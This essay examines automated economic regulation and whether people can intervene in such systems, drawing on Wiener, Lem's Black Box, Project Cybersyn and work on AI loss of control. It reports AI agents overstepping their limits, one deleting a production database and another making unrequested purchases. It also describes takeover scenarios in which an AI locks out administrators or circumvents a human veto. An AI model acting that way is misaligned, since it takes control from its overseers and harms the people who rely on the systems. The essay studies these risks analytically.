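# Automated regulation of the economy and the human ability to intervene

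## What it takes for people to intervene in an automated system

Automated regulation is the use of a machine or program to keep a quantity near a target without a person making each adjustment. Room heating, power grids and water networks work this way. Since the middle of the twentieth century, writers on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies) have asked how far the method could go, and whether one system could monitor a whole economy, model it in real time and steer it. The idea raised a worry, which has returned in the literature on AI safety, that people might come to rely on such a system and no longer be able to readily correct it or switch it off. How seriously to take this worry depends on what intervention requires, much of which can already be seen in small machines.

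### Regulators and control loops

A regulator is any device, program or institution that acts on a system to keep chosen quantities within bounds. For example, when someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, it measures the air temperature, compares it with 20, and switches the boiler on if the room is too cold or off if it is warm enough. Engineers call this repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting a control loop. Anything that pushes the temperature away from its target, such as a cold night, is a disturbance.

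The thermostat responds only to temperature, regardless of what changed it. This makes it cheap and robust. But if someone opens a window to cool the room without changing the setting, they only add a disturbance, and the boiler burns harder to offset it.

A power grid runs on the same principle, but it stores little energy compared with what flows through it, so generation has to match consumption almost second by second. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether the two are in balance. When demand rises above supply, the extra load slows the spinning generators and the frequency drops across the whole grid. Governors, the speed controllers on individual turbines, stop the fall by letting in more steam or water within seconds. Over the following minutes, software in a control centre sends new output targets to selected power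 stations and brings the frequency back to normal. Human operators work more slowly, scheduling plants, calling up reserves and preparing for the next day's peak. If the frequency still falls past a preset point, relays cut off blocks of customers without a human order.

People run the power grid by setting its targets and limits, and they leave the balancing to machines because people are too slow to do it by hand. They also rely on a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to each possible action. For example, a simulation of the network can show which lines would overload if a given power station failed.

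The larger worry is automated institutions, meaning firms, markets or public bodies in which software makes most of the routine decisions. The regulated quantities in them include prices, credit and stocks of goods, and many regulators act on one another at once.

### Override, shutdown and the right to use them

Intervention is any human action that changes what an automated system is doing. An override countermands or changes a decision while the system keeps running, as when a grid operator rejects the software's instruction to one power station and leaves the rest of the schedule alone. A shutdown stops the whole system. To override well, a person has to understand the decision and have a better one. Shutting down takes less understanding, but then there has to be a fallback, another way of doing the job, manual or automatic, that works while the system is out of action. A householder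 with a faulty thermostat can switch the boiler by hand. Grid operators who turned off every automatic loop would probably cause a blackout. This is a case of dependence, in which stopping the system causes serious harm because no adequate fallback exists.

The European Union's AI Act treats the two kinds of intervention separately. Its oversight rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* as amended to July 2026, require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people in charge to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A separate item covers interrupting the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state depends on the system: a boiler is safe on most days when it is idle, but engineers have to design the safe state in advance for a system that keeps a power grid stable, and that state may not be off.

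These duties are not yet in force. According to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 for specified uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators postponed them partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards.

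Even in force, a law of this kind gives people the right to intervene but not necessarily the practical ability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system and still find intervention harder and harder, because it has no workable alternative. They add that stopping a component may not stop the process it belongs to, because other copies may be running elsewhere and other people or programs may already have acted on its outputs.

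According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people's practical ability to intervene depends on six factors: whether they can locate the process, observe its behaviour, find someone with effective authority, and isolate the parts, as well as how much depends on the system and what fallback exists. They do not measure these factors or give a formula for combining them, so the list is a checklist for an inspector rather than a finding about any real installation. They also do not think people will inevitably lose the ability to intervene. People can often stop a model on known hardware by cutting its power, and tested fallbacks and retained expertise make interruption easier.

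### What being in control means

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining control, whereas most writing on AI and loss of control begins with the loss. In the paper's definition, people are in control if they can choose plausible goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. A goal is plausible if it is within their reach and would not come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and lottery winners do not control their win, because the same method would not reliably work again.

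Control in this sense attaches to goals, and only indirectly to machines. Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal (a person, a firm, a state) from the system it uses to reach the goal. They then require four things:

- The entity must be able to set goals and to re-set them. A householder whose dial has jammed at 20°C has a perfectly good heating system and has lost control of the temperature.
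- The system needs a working control loop. Sensing, deciding and acting can each fail separately, as when the thermostat hangs in direct sunlight or the boiler switch sticks.
- The system needs enough variety, meaning enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it meets, a condition that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety. A boiler too small for a blizzard lacks it. So does a thermostat that takes one reading a year, or a powerful boiler that someone has configured never to run at full output.
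- The goals of the parts must align sufficiently with the goals of the whole. A delivery company stays in control only if its drivers' aims, where they touch the company's, point the same way.

The more variety an agent has in its responses, the harder it is to keep aligned with the goals of whoever it works for. A driver with wide discretion can find a way around a closed road, but can also do things the company doesn't want. Strict rules prevent this but also stop the driver from taking a detour. Anyone who delegates to software faces the same trade-off.

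Chin and colleagues define control using a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns yes if *s* can reliably deliver *g*, and no otherwise. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which the answer is yes. An entity can therefore control one goal and not another, even where one is a sub-goal of the other. This is why automation is not in itself a loss of control. Engineers gave up control of individual turbine valves and gained a steady frequency, which no team of people turning valves could have delivered.

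The framework also explains how human oversight can fail even when nothing is broken. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for them to follow. Unable to choose among the possible responses, the person does nothing and so no longer takes part in the process they are supposed to oversee. Anyone who compared the task with the person's abilities when the job was created could have predicted this.

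Chin and colleagues discuss the view of two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it, and that controlling something like a political system is a fantasy. They reply that observing a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it amounts to control if doing so reliably produces the outcomes someone wanted. That seems right as far as it goes, but the dispute then becomes about what counts as reliable, and they leave the meanings of both "reliable" and "plausible" to be settled in each context. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about an economy and still disagree about whether its government controls it.

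The definition is also very wide. It covers an airline chatbot that promises discounts against company policy, and courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, where people lose control although no AI has gained any. Chin and colleagues accept that, by this definition, loss of control has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything like superintelligence.

### Narrower definitions of losing control

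Emergency planners need a narrower definition. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) limit "loss of control" to cases where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This describes an event that people could respond to. They found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when such an event should trigger an emergency response, and a definition as broad as Chin and colleagues' would do little to help set one.

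The RAND definition covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out most of the systems in an automated economy, such as grid controllers and programs that set prices or grant loans. Thousands of these programs, each working as instructed, could together leave a government unable to change course, and Somani and colleagues would not count this as an incident.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort the cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three categories came out of the exercise:

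- *Deviation* covers harm that is easy to contain and falls below about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control.
- *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
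- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

Real incidents so far fall under Deviation. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Chin and colleagues' definition would count both, since each owner failed to get the system to meet a goal.

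The method behind the $1.4 billion line suits sudden disasters better than slow ones, though the line appeals to officials who want to avoid false alarms. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so their chart cannot identify a mild harm that nobody can stop. They also excluded gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain, while conceding that control can be lost so gradually that the moment of loss is hard to identify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges gradual emergence the most likely kind. If that is correct, the scenarios whose harm is easiest to estimate in dollars are a poor guide to which scenarios are likely.

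Definitions also differ on whether the loss of control must be permanent. Stix and colleagues contrast the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The taxonomy in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. This distinction matters in practice because, when control cannot be regained, only resilience that people built beforehand helps.

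Safety engineers offer a definition that fits infrastructure better. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say a controller has lost control when the system leaves its safety constraints, the bounds within which it is supposed to operate. This can happen while every component works as intended, and the definition applies to a power grid as well as a chatbot. They also take from the International AI Safety Report the distinction between active loss, where an AI undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exercising it. Their worked analysis covers a simple control loop, and they leave for later the systems with no single controller, which include market economies.

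In automated regulation of an economy, loss of control is usefully defined broadly as a state in which people can no longer set a system's goals or reliably get it to meet them. The broad definition is useful because the feared outcome may involve neither a rogue machine nor a sudden crisis.

### Four questions for anyone who wants to intervene

Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. They accept that full understanding is sometimes unnecessary, since a warning sign can trigger an automatic limit before anyone has worked out the cause. Whether a particular person can intervene in a particular system depends on four questions, and a "no" to any one of them is usually enough to make the attempt fail.

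To intervene, a supervisor must know that something is wrong. The instruments may give false readings, as they did when ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 before its crash in 2009. The system may be too complex for the supervisor to tell a fault from an unusual but sound action. Or the supervisor may have stopped checking after years of correct results.

To intervene, people must know what is happening in time to act. A grid operator can read the frequency as well as an automatic governor, but several seconds too late to do what the governor does. When a control loop runs faster than people can react, they influence it through the limits they set beforehand.

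To act, a person needs skill, which fades in people who no longer do the work, and a channel through which the action reaches the machine. They also need authority that others recognise, and a firm or market may have no one with that authority. The regulator can also cancel the action. For example, if someone opens a window to cool a heated room, the thermostat runs the boiler harder to bring the temperature back up.

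Whether people intervene depends partly on what they would lose by stopping the system. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, engineers had identified the danger to the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. With an automated economic regulator, the harm from stopping depends first on whether anything else can move food and clear payments in the meantime. It also depends on competitors, since a firm with a good manual procedure may still be unable to afford a pause that its rivals do not take.

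## Early warnings about machines that regulate an economy

The idea of a machine that runs an economy is about as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* printed an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, about a coming *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, the book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the new field two months earlier. France had no real computer at the time, as Triclot points out in *La machine à gouverner* (2010), so Dubarle was describing a use for machines that hardly existed.

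### A machine for governing

Dubarle started from existing anti-aircraft gun directors, which predicted where a pilot who knew he was under fire would probably fly next. He asked why a similar machine should not collect data on production and the market, and work out from the average psychology of human beings how the situation would probably develop. In Wiener's English translation, the machine also takes account of the "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French original, reprinted by the activist group Pièces et main d’œuvre in *Règne machinal* (2021), has "mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", which can also mean the steps a government could take. On that reading, the machine would compare policies as well as make forecasts, and would need a world model to do so.

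He then imagined an apparatus that covered every political decision. He used John von Neumann's theory of games to treat government as a game with many players. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every field and the only coordinator of all the separate decisions. Without using violence, the state could then offer anyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. A firm that refused to cooperate, for example, would face a state that had foreseen its moves.

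Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon. It would need a great deal of data, and its forecasts would be unstable, because people change the rules of the game as they play, partly in reaction to the results so far. He cited the Gallup organisation's polls, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election victory. As far as he could judge, such forecasts would be stable only if the mass of people were either ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit or willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He called this a lesson of cold mathematics but gave no derivation. A published forecast can still come true when nobody has a reason to act against it, so his conclusion applies at most where the players' interests conflict, as they often do in an economy.

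Wiener translated a long passage of the article in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), but disagreed with it about the danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, because it could not yet account for the enormous range of things people might do. He feared instead that one group of people would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, or that political leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners followed game theory as a routine.

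Wiener counted organisations as machines. If a bureau, an army or a corporation uses people as cogs, he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He argued that people should examine the rules of a machine that cannot learn before they let it decide anything, because it will carry out its instructions literally. He also warned that a machine that learns may not decide as they would have.

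### When criticism comes too late

By 1960 learning machines worried Wiener more. IBM's draughts programs scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and they adjusted the weights by going back over earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener used them to dispute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

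He conceded that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but they might need longer to do so than the machine needed to finish its task. Human criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", as with a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. People's understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance to prevent a disaster.

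Wiener added that people need information as well as power. He compared a machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body. Even if people can turn off a machine that handles data faster than they can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

One of Wiener's examples fits the argument badly. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a large stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months was enough time for him to notice the unsold bottles. He goes bankrupt because the program maximizes output when he wanted profit, and because nobody checks the sales. The example better supports Wiener's other warning, that people who cannot interfere efficiently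 with a machine should check beforehand that they have given it the goal they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also said that the timing problem arises whenever two controllers with very different time scales have to work together, even if the machine is not the faster one. For example, someone trying to steer the development of science acts on a shorter time scale than science does, and may not live to see the results. A regulator of a whole economy could cause both kinds of timing problem, since it might change prices within seconds and birth rates over decades.

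### From a steel mill to an economic ruler

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, best known for *Solaris*, took the argument furthest in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long work of speculation about technology. The University of Minnesota Press published Joanna Zylinska's English translation in 2013. In a chapter on thinking machines, Lem starts with one factory and builds up to a national economy.

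Lem begins with the black box, a device whose users know which outputs follow from which inputs but not how it produces them. He expected engineers to build regulators of this kind, because only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, and because people can use a thing without understanding it. For example, a person can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the calculations the brain performs.

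Lem took his example of an industrial black box from Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics whom he mistook for an American. In Lem's account, Beer wanted to give a steel mill a "brain" that would reorganise the mill to restore its balance whenever the supply of coal, ore or labour changed, demand shifted, or the mill's own costs rose. Beer had modelled the system on a living organism, which has no criterion of value except survival. Critics therefore asked whether the mill might destroy its competitors to survive, and whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if nobody needed steel any more. Beer replied that a board of owners would sit above the brain and take the general decisions.

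Lem thought this only appeared to settle the matter. The brain would still lay off workers or cut their pay whenever that was necessary to run the mill as well as possible. The designers could make it refer every such decision to a manager, but then the mill would no longer regulate itself. If they let it act alone, a mill that did its job too well might bankrupt all its rivals and bring down the country's economy. If they wrote labour law into the program, the workers would be safer, but the mill might do more harm to rival firms or steelmakers abroad.

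So Lem put a second machine above the first, a higher Black Box with no direct authority over people. It would govern the factory boxes and hold them to labour law, fair dealing with competitors and the goal of full employment. It could not know everything from the start, so it would have to learn from its mistakes, and the country might go through a series of terrible crises in the meantime. Its instructions might also conflict, for example if it had to both automate production and reduce unemployment. Even after it had learned more than all the economists together, it would act on partial knowledge, and it might prevent some distant danger in a way that shocked its designers.

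### The advisers and their brake

Lem then supposes that the box forecasts a fall in the standard of living because the population is growing too fast. The box also has data on a chemical that does not harm health but leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year. The efficient solution is to add traces of the chemical to the drinking water and keep this secret, because people who knew would drink from rivers and wells, and the birth rate would recover. Lem calls this kind of government cryptocracy. Dubarle had reached much the same conclusion through game theory, arguing that the machine's forecasts would hold only if people did not understand them or did not resist.

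The designers therefore add two safeguards. The program has to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body gets a safety brake. The advisers read about the plan for the water supply and stop it.

Anyone can see what is wrong with secretly drugging the water, but most of the box's measures would be harder to judge. One might be a small change in a subsidy or a freight charge, with effects that nobody could trace through the rest of the economy. The box could not explain the measure, because it would have no description of its own workings. Lem says that in the great majority of cases the advisers would not know whether to pull the brake.

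Stanisław Lem considered a box that would regulate society, with advisers who could veto its decisions whenever they were in doubt. But regulation consists of corrections, so every veto would leave something uncorrected. After enough vetoes the box would no longer be regulating anything, and Lem expected society to fall into chaos. He also asked whose interests the advisers would represent. He thought that advisers in the United States of his day would have used the veto to block free health care and state pensions.

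A veto also leaves the population growing, so the box looks for another way to slow growth, perhaps by encouraging later marriage or making small families better off. If the advisers block these measures, or the measures fail, it tries something less direct. In one of Lem's examples, a medicine against tooth decay causes a genetic mutation that has no effect on fertility by itself. A popular baldness treatment has already spread a different mutation, and fertility falls when the two occur together. The box has no information about genes and promotes the medicine only because its use correlates with slower population growth.

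The box reports the correlation to the advisers, as its program requires. They test the medicine on animals, which take nothing for baldness, and find no effect on fertility, so they have no reason to use the brake. The box has concealed nothing, and Lem insists that it is no "electronic Satan". It searches for statistical connections and uses the ones that help it reach its target. A century later, a high standard of living might come with a short tail on every sixth child, or a less intelligent population, since intelligent people are harder to regulate.

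### Opacity, targets and reach

Lem offers this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, but it is a thought experiment without data. He admits that the tooth-decay story is crude, but defends it by pointing to thalidomide, a sedative that had recently caused thousands of severe birth defects. Whether the argument applies to a real system depends on which of his assumptions it requires, and different steps require different ones.

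The advisers' difficulty with ordinary measures depends on the box being opaque. If they could see why the box had chosen a subsidy, they could check at least some of the reasons. Lem is inconsistent about how opaque the box is. He first says that the designers will not know how it works, mainly because they do not need to. A few pages later he says that nobody can know. If the first claim is right, a cautious society could pay to have the box inspected. In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (2026), Brown argues that Lem's boxes anticipated today's neural networks, which people train rather than design. Those networks fall between Lem's two descriptions, since researchers can read every number inside one but can explain only part of what it does.

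In the tooth-decay case, the advisers go wrong because nobody understands the biology and because their experiment leaves out the second drug. Opacity is not the cause, since the advisers already have all of the box's information, which is one correlation. A study of people who took both drugs might have made a difference.

The harm from overriding the machine too often doesn't depend on how opaque the machine is or what target it pursues. Clerks applying a simple published rule would also stop regulating the economy if someone overruled them every day. If markets and ministries can still do the work, a machine under constant veto wastes money but doesn't cause chaos. Stopping it is dangerous only when there is no adequate fallback, and Lem assumes without argument that there is none.

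The box gets round the ban because its target is fixed, while its opacity affects whether anyone notices. A thermostat, which is not opaque, works against an open window in the same way. The veto removes one measure but leaves the target and the gap that the box acts to close. To stop the box from finding other routes, the advisers would have to change the target, for instance by accepting a lower standard of living or by giving people's freedom to have children a value of its own. Deleting the birth rate from the data would not be enough, because the box could still find that the tooth medicine goes together with a higher standard of living, and would promote it for that reason.

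The box also needs wide influence. Lem's box can affect water, medicine, marriage and family incomes, so it nearly always has another way to reach its goal. A box that could only set the price of steel would soon run out of options. But limiting what a regulator may do also reduces its variety and makes it a worse regulator, a trade-off that Chin and colleagues describe for anyone who delegates.

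Lem concluded that letting machines regulate societies is "possible yet undesirable". One reason is that a society's goals change, so a machine that suits people when they switch it on may later work against them. Another is that people want to know about the whole system they live in, whereas the parts of a machine need only the information required for their own tasks. He also expected trouble wherever a society barred the machine from changing something, such as private ownership. The machine would then have fewer options and might be able to keep order only by force. He compared such stability to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps.

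He had no objection to using such machines for particular economic and administrative tasks. Above all, he wanted scientists to use black boxes to model societies and learn how they behave, while people made the decisions. He called this cybernetic sociology. The approach is sensible, but it would not necessarily have prevented what happened in his best example. Since the tooth medicine was good for teeth, officials might well have promoted it even if the machine had only advised them.

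### Project Cybersyn

Seven years after Lem's book appeared, Beer had the chance to apply his ideas to a country. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at CORFO, Chile's state development corporation, wrote to ask for his help. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industries faster than it could manage them. The resulting project, Cybersyn, lasted from November 1971 until the military coup of September 1973.

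The system used little data. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), by the historian Eden Medina, describes how engineers visited the plants and chose about five critical indicators for each, such as raw materials or energy used. They also tracked "social unease", measured as the share of employees absent on a given day. The firms sent their figures to Santiago by telex, a network of terminals for typed messages, and a single mainframe computer processed them. According to Medina, each firm could send data only once a day, although Beer had described real-time control in his early reports. When delays on the first computer passed 48 hours, the team moved to a less busy one.

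The software, Cyberstride, discarded figures within the normal range and passed on the rest. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from her 2011 book, that it used Bayesian forecasting, a method that revises its estimates as each new figure arrives. This allowed it to classify an odd figure as a passing anomaly, the start of a trend or a lasting jump to a new level.

In Beer's design, people made the decisions. A figure outside its range triggered a warning only to the manager the government had appointed to the firm, who had a fixed time to deal with the problem in his own way. If he failed, the warning went to the committee for that branch of industry, and then to CORFO's general management. Engineers set the time allowed for each firm. Beer called this "designing freedom" because it determined how long a firm could work on a problem before its superiors were warned.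 He had reserved a place for President Allende at the top of his model, where the steel mill had its board of owners. When Beer explained this, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" ("the people").

In practice the warnings did not always follow this path. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the firms' managers, although the managers' freedom depended on that step. Much of the rest of the system was unfinished. By May 1973 it covered about 27 per cent of the nationalised industries. A simulator of the whole economy remained experimental, and the operations room, a circle of seven chairs facing screens, was never used regularly.

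Unlike Lem's box, which acts unless somebody stops it, Cybersyn did nothing to the economy until somebody acted on a warning, so nobody needed a way to stop it. A manager who disagreed with a warning could ignore it and answer to his superiors later. Engineers had chosen the indicators and their ranges by hand, so an official could find out why a warning had appeared. The software also had no single target. Cybersyn was therefore much closer to the limited uses that Lem accepted, and its history cannot test his argument or show whether a ruling machine would be safe.

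The system was also too narrow for Chile's crisis. It tracked production, while the country's worst problems were inflation, black-market hoarding, a shortage of foreign credit and organised opposition. Flores came to think it could not regulate problems of that size, even if the team finished it.

The telex network was the most useful part, and it made no decisions. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, officials sent about 2,000 messages a day over it to find out which roads were open and where fuel and trucks were needed. One CORFO official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. After the strike, the government also received daily reports on the economy based on figures a few days old. It had previously waited about six months for such figures.

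Opponents in Chile attacked the project as a means of surveillance, and a right-wing magazine announced that the government was controlling people by computer. Beer insisted that he was giving power to the workers, but most of them never heard of the system, and engineers often ignored the workers and dealt with management. Beer also warned that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if a government adopted them without the new form of management they belonged to. Wiener had seen the same danger in Dubarle's machine. Medina reports that during 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited Beer to build them comparable systems.

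## Why a successful regulator comes to contain a model

Lem supposed that his Black Box would learn more about the economy than all the economists together, but he did not show that it would have to. Since 1970 several mathematicians have tried to prove that anything that regulates a system well enough must acquire knowledge of that system. If they were right, engineers who wanted only a good regulator might end up building something that deserves to be called intelligent. The proofs support the narrower conclusion that a system must contain a fairly accurate model of its surroundings if it can reach many different goals, each over a long series of steps. A regulator with only one job can do it perfectly while containing almost no knowledge.

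The model here is a world model, which predicts the effects of possible actions. In computer vision, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the term often means a program that generates consistent video or 3D scenes. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a world model as keeping only the distinctions that an agent needs for its tasks, so it does not have to be a miniature copy of the world. A model for planning train timetables, for example, needs travel times but not the colour of the trains.

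### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that model-building is a necessary part of regulation. They consider a system that can be in various states and a regulator that can take various actions. The state and the action together determine the outcome. At an airport, for example, the state includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and the actions are those taken in the control tower.

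"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. With two outcomes that occur 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.88 bits. At 80 and 20 per cent it is 0.72 bits, and if one outcome always occurs it is zero. The best regulator is the one that produces the lowest entropy. This measure depends only on how consistent the outcomes are, so a heater that always keeps a room at 40°C scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20°C.

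Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. They call the regulator a model of the system in the sense that its action is a function of the system's state.

The proof first shows that all the actions a best regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that some led to outcome 1 and others to outcome 2. The designer could then make the regulator produce the more common of the two outcomes a little more often. That would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not one of the best. Since all the actions in a given state lead to the same outcome, the designer can keep one action for each state and drop the rest without changing any outcome. Conant and Ashby concede that some regulators do equally well without being models, but call them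 "unnecessarily complex".

The proof assumes that each state of the system has a fixed probability. Conant and Ashby add that if the probabilities drift slowly, the regulator needs a model that changes with them. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state and can respond to it directly.

Their paper gives a more intuitive reason for thinking that good regulators need models. A thermostat waits for an error and then corrects it, so it can never remove the variation completely. A cow can respond before the error occurs. If someone puts a thermometer in its brain and blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat in advance. To act on a cause before its effect arrives, a regulator needs some built-in link between the two, which is closer to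 what most people mean by a model.

### Doorstops and detectives

The theorem's definition of a model is very broad. In the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that a device that copied the state of the system to its output would qualify. So would a device that did the same thing in every state, since a constant is also a function. In Wentworth's restatement, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then decides what to do, whether or not it does so internally.

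Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, a planner at a relief agency might read the morning's reports from all the warehouses, keep one page of notes, and learn only in the afternoon which town needs what. Any report might matter, so the notes have to cover everything that bears on any possible request. If the planner must also keep the notes as short as possible and still make the best possible decision every time, the notes will amount to exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the state of the warehouses after reading the reports.

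This argument assumes that information arrives in more than one batch, that using memory carries a penalty, that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, and that the range of later tasks is wide enough. The range is wide enough if any two different sets of probabilities would lead to different decisions on at least one task. Few real regulators meet these conditions exactly, but later, stronger results also rest on the argument's central idea that a regulator has to remember a great deal when it does not yet know its task.

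In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to every good regulator by using a weaker definition of a model. They call a regulator good if it and its surroundings, starting anywhere in some set of acceptable situations, always stay within that set. An observer can then treat each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the surroundings might be in. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive, even if the regulator cannot observe everything.

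However, good regulation alone is not evidence of an interesting model, because the observer attributes the beliefs to the regulator, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes. A thermostat that is either on or off can have at most two beliefs about the room.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove that a machine with a wide enough range of abilities must contain a model of its surroundings. They derive this from what the machine can do. For such machines, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps looking at its surroundings does not need an internal one.

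In the set-up used by Richens and colleagues, an environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in one state, the environment moves to each possible next state with a fixed probability *P*. The world model they look for is the complete list of these probabilities.

Here, a goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. A goal may require something to happen now, at the next step or eventually. It may also chain sub-goals in order and allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The goal depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain.

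The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability in the environment, with an error of at most

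|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event follows an action half the time (*P* = 0.5) and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error at depth 10 is at most √(0.5 / 8.1), or about 0.25, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At depth 1,000, the error is at most about 0.02. Depth matters much more than the failure rate. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) would give an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability at depth 1,000.

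The guarantee is weakest for rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 1,000 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This matters in an economy, where a regulator would need to know about rare events such as bank runs.

In the proof, an experimenter obtains the estimates by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a warehouse is short of flour, and an order to a certain mill arrives the next day with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action A and then place 100 such orders, with at most *k* arriving the next day, or it can take action B and then place 100 such orders, with more than *k* arriving the next day. The agent's first action shows which alternative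 it has chosen.

If *k* is 20, a competent agent chooses B, and if *k* is 90, it chooses A. As the experimenter raises *k*, a perfect agent switches from B to A at 70, which gives the estimate of 70/100, or 0.7. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. The experimenter repeats the process for every combination of state, action and result. The agent has to be competent only at these bets, a small subset of the goals of that depth.

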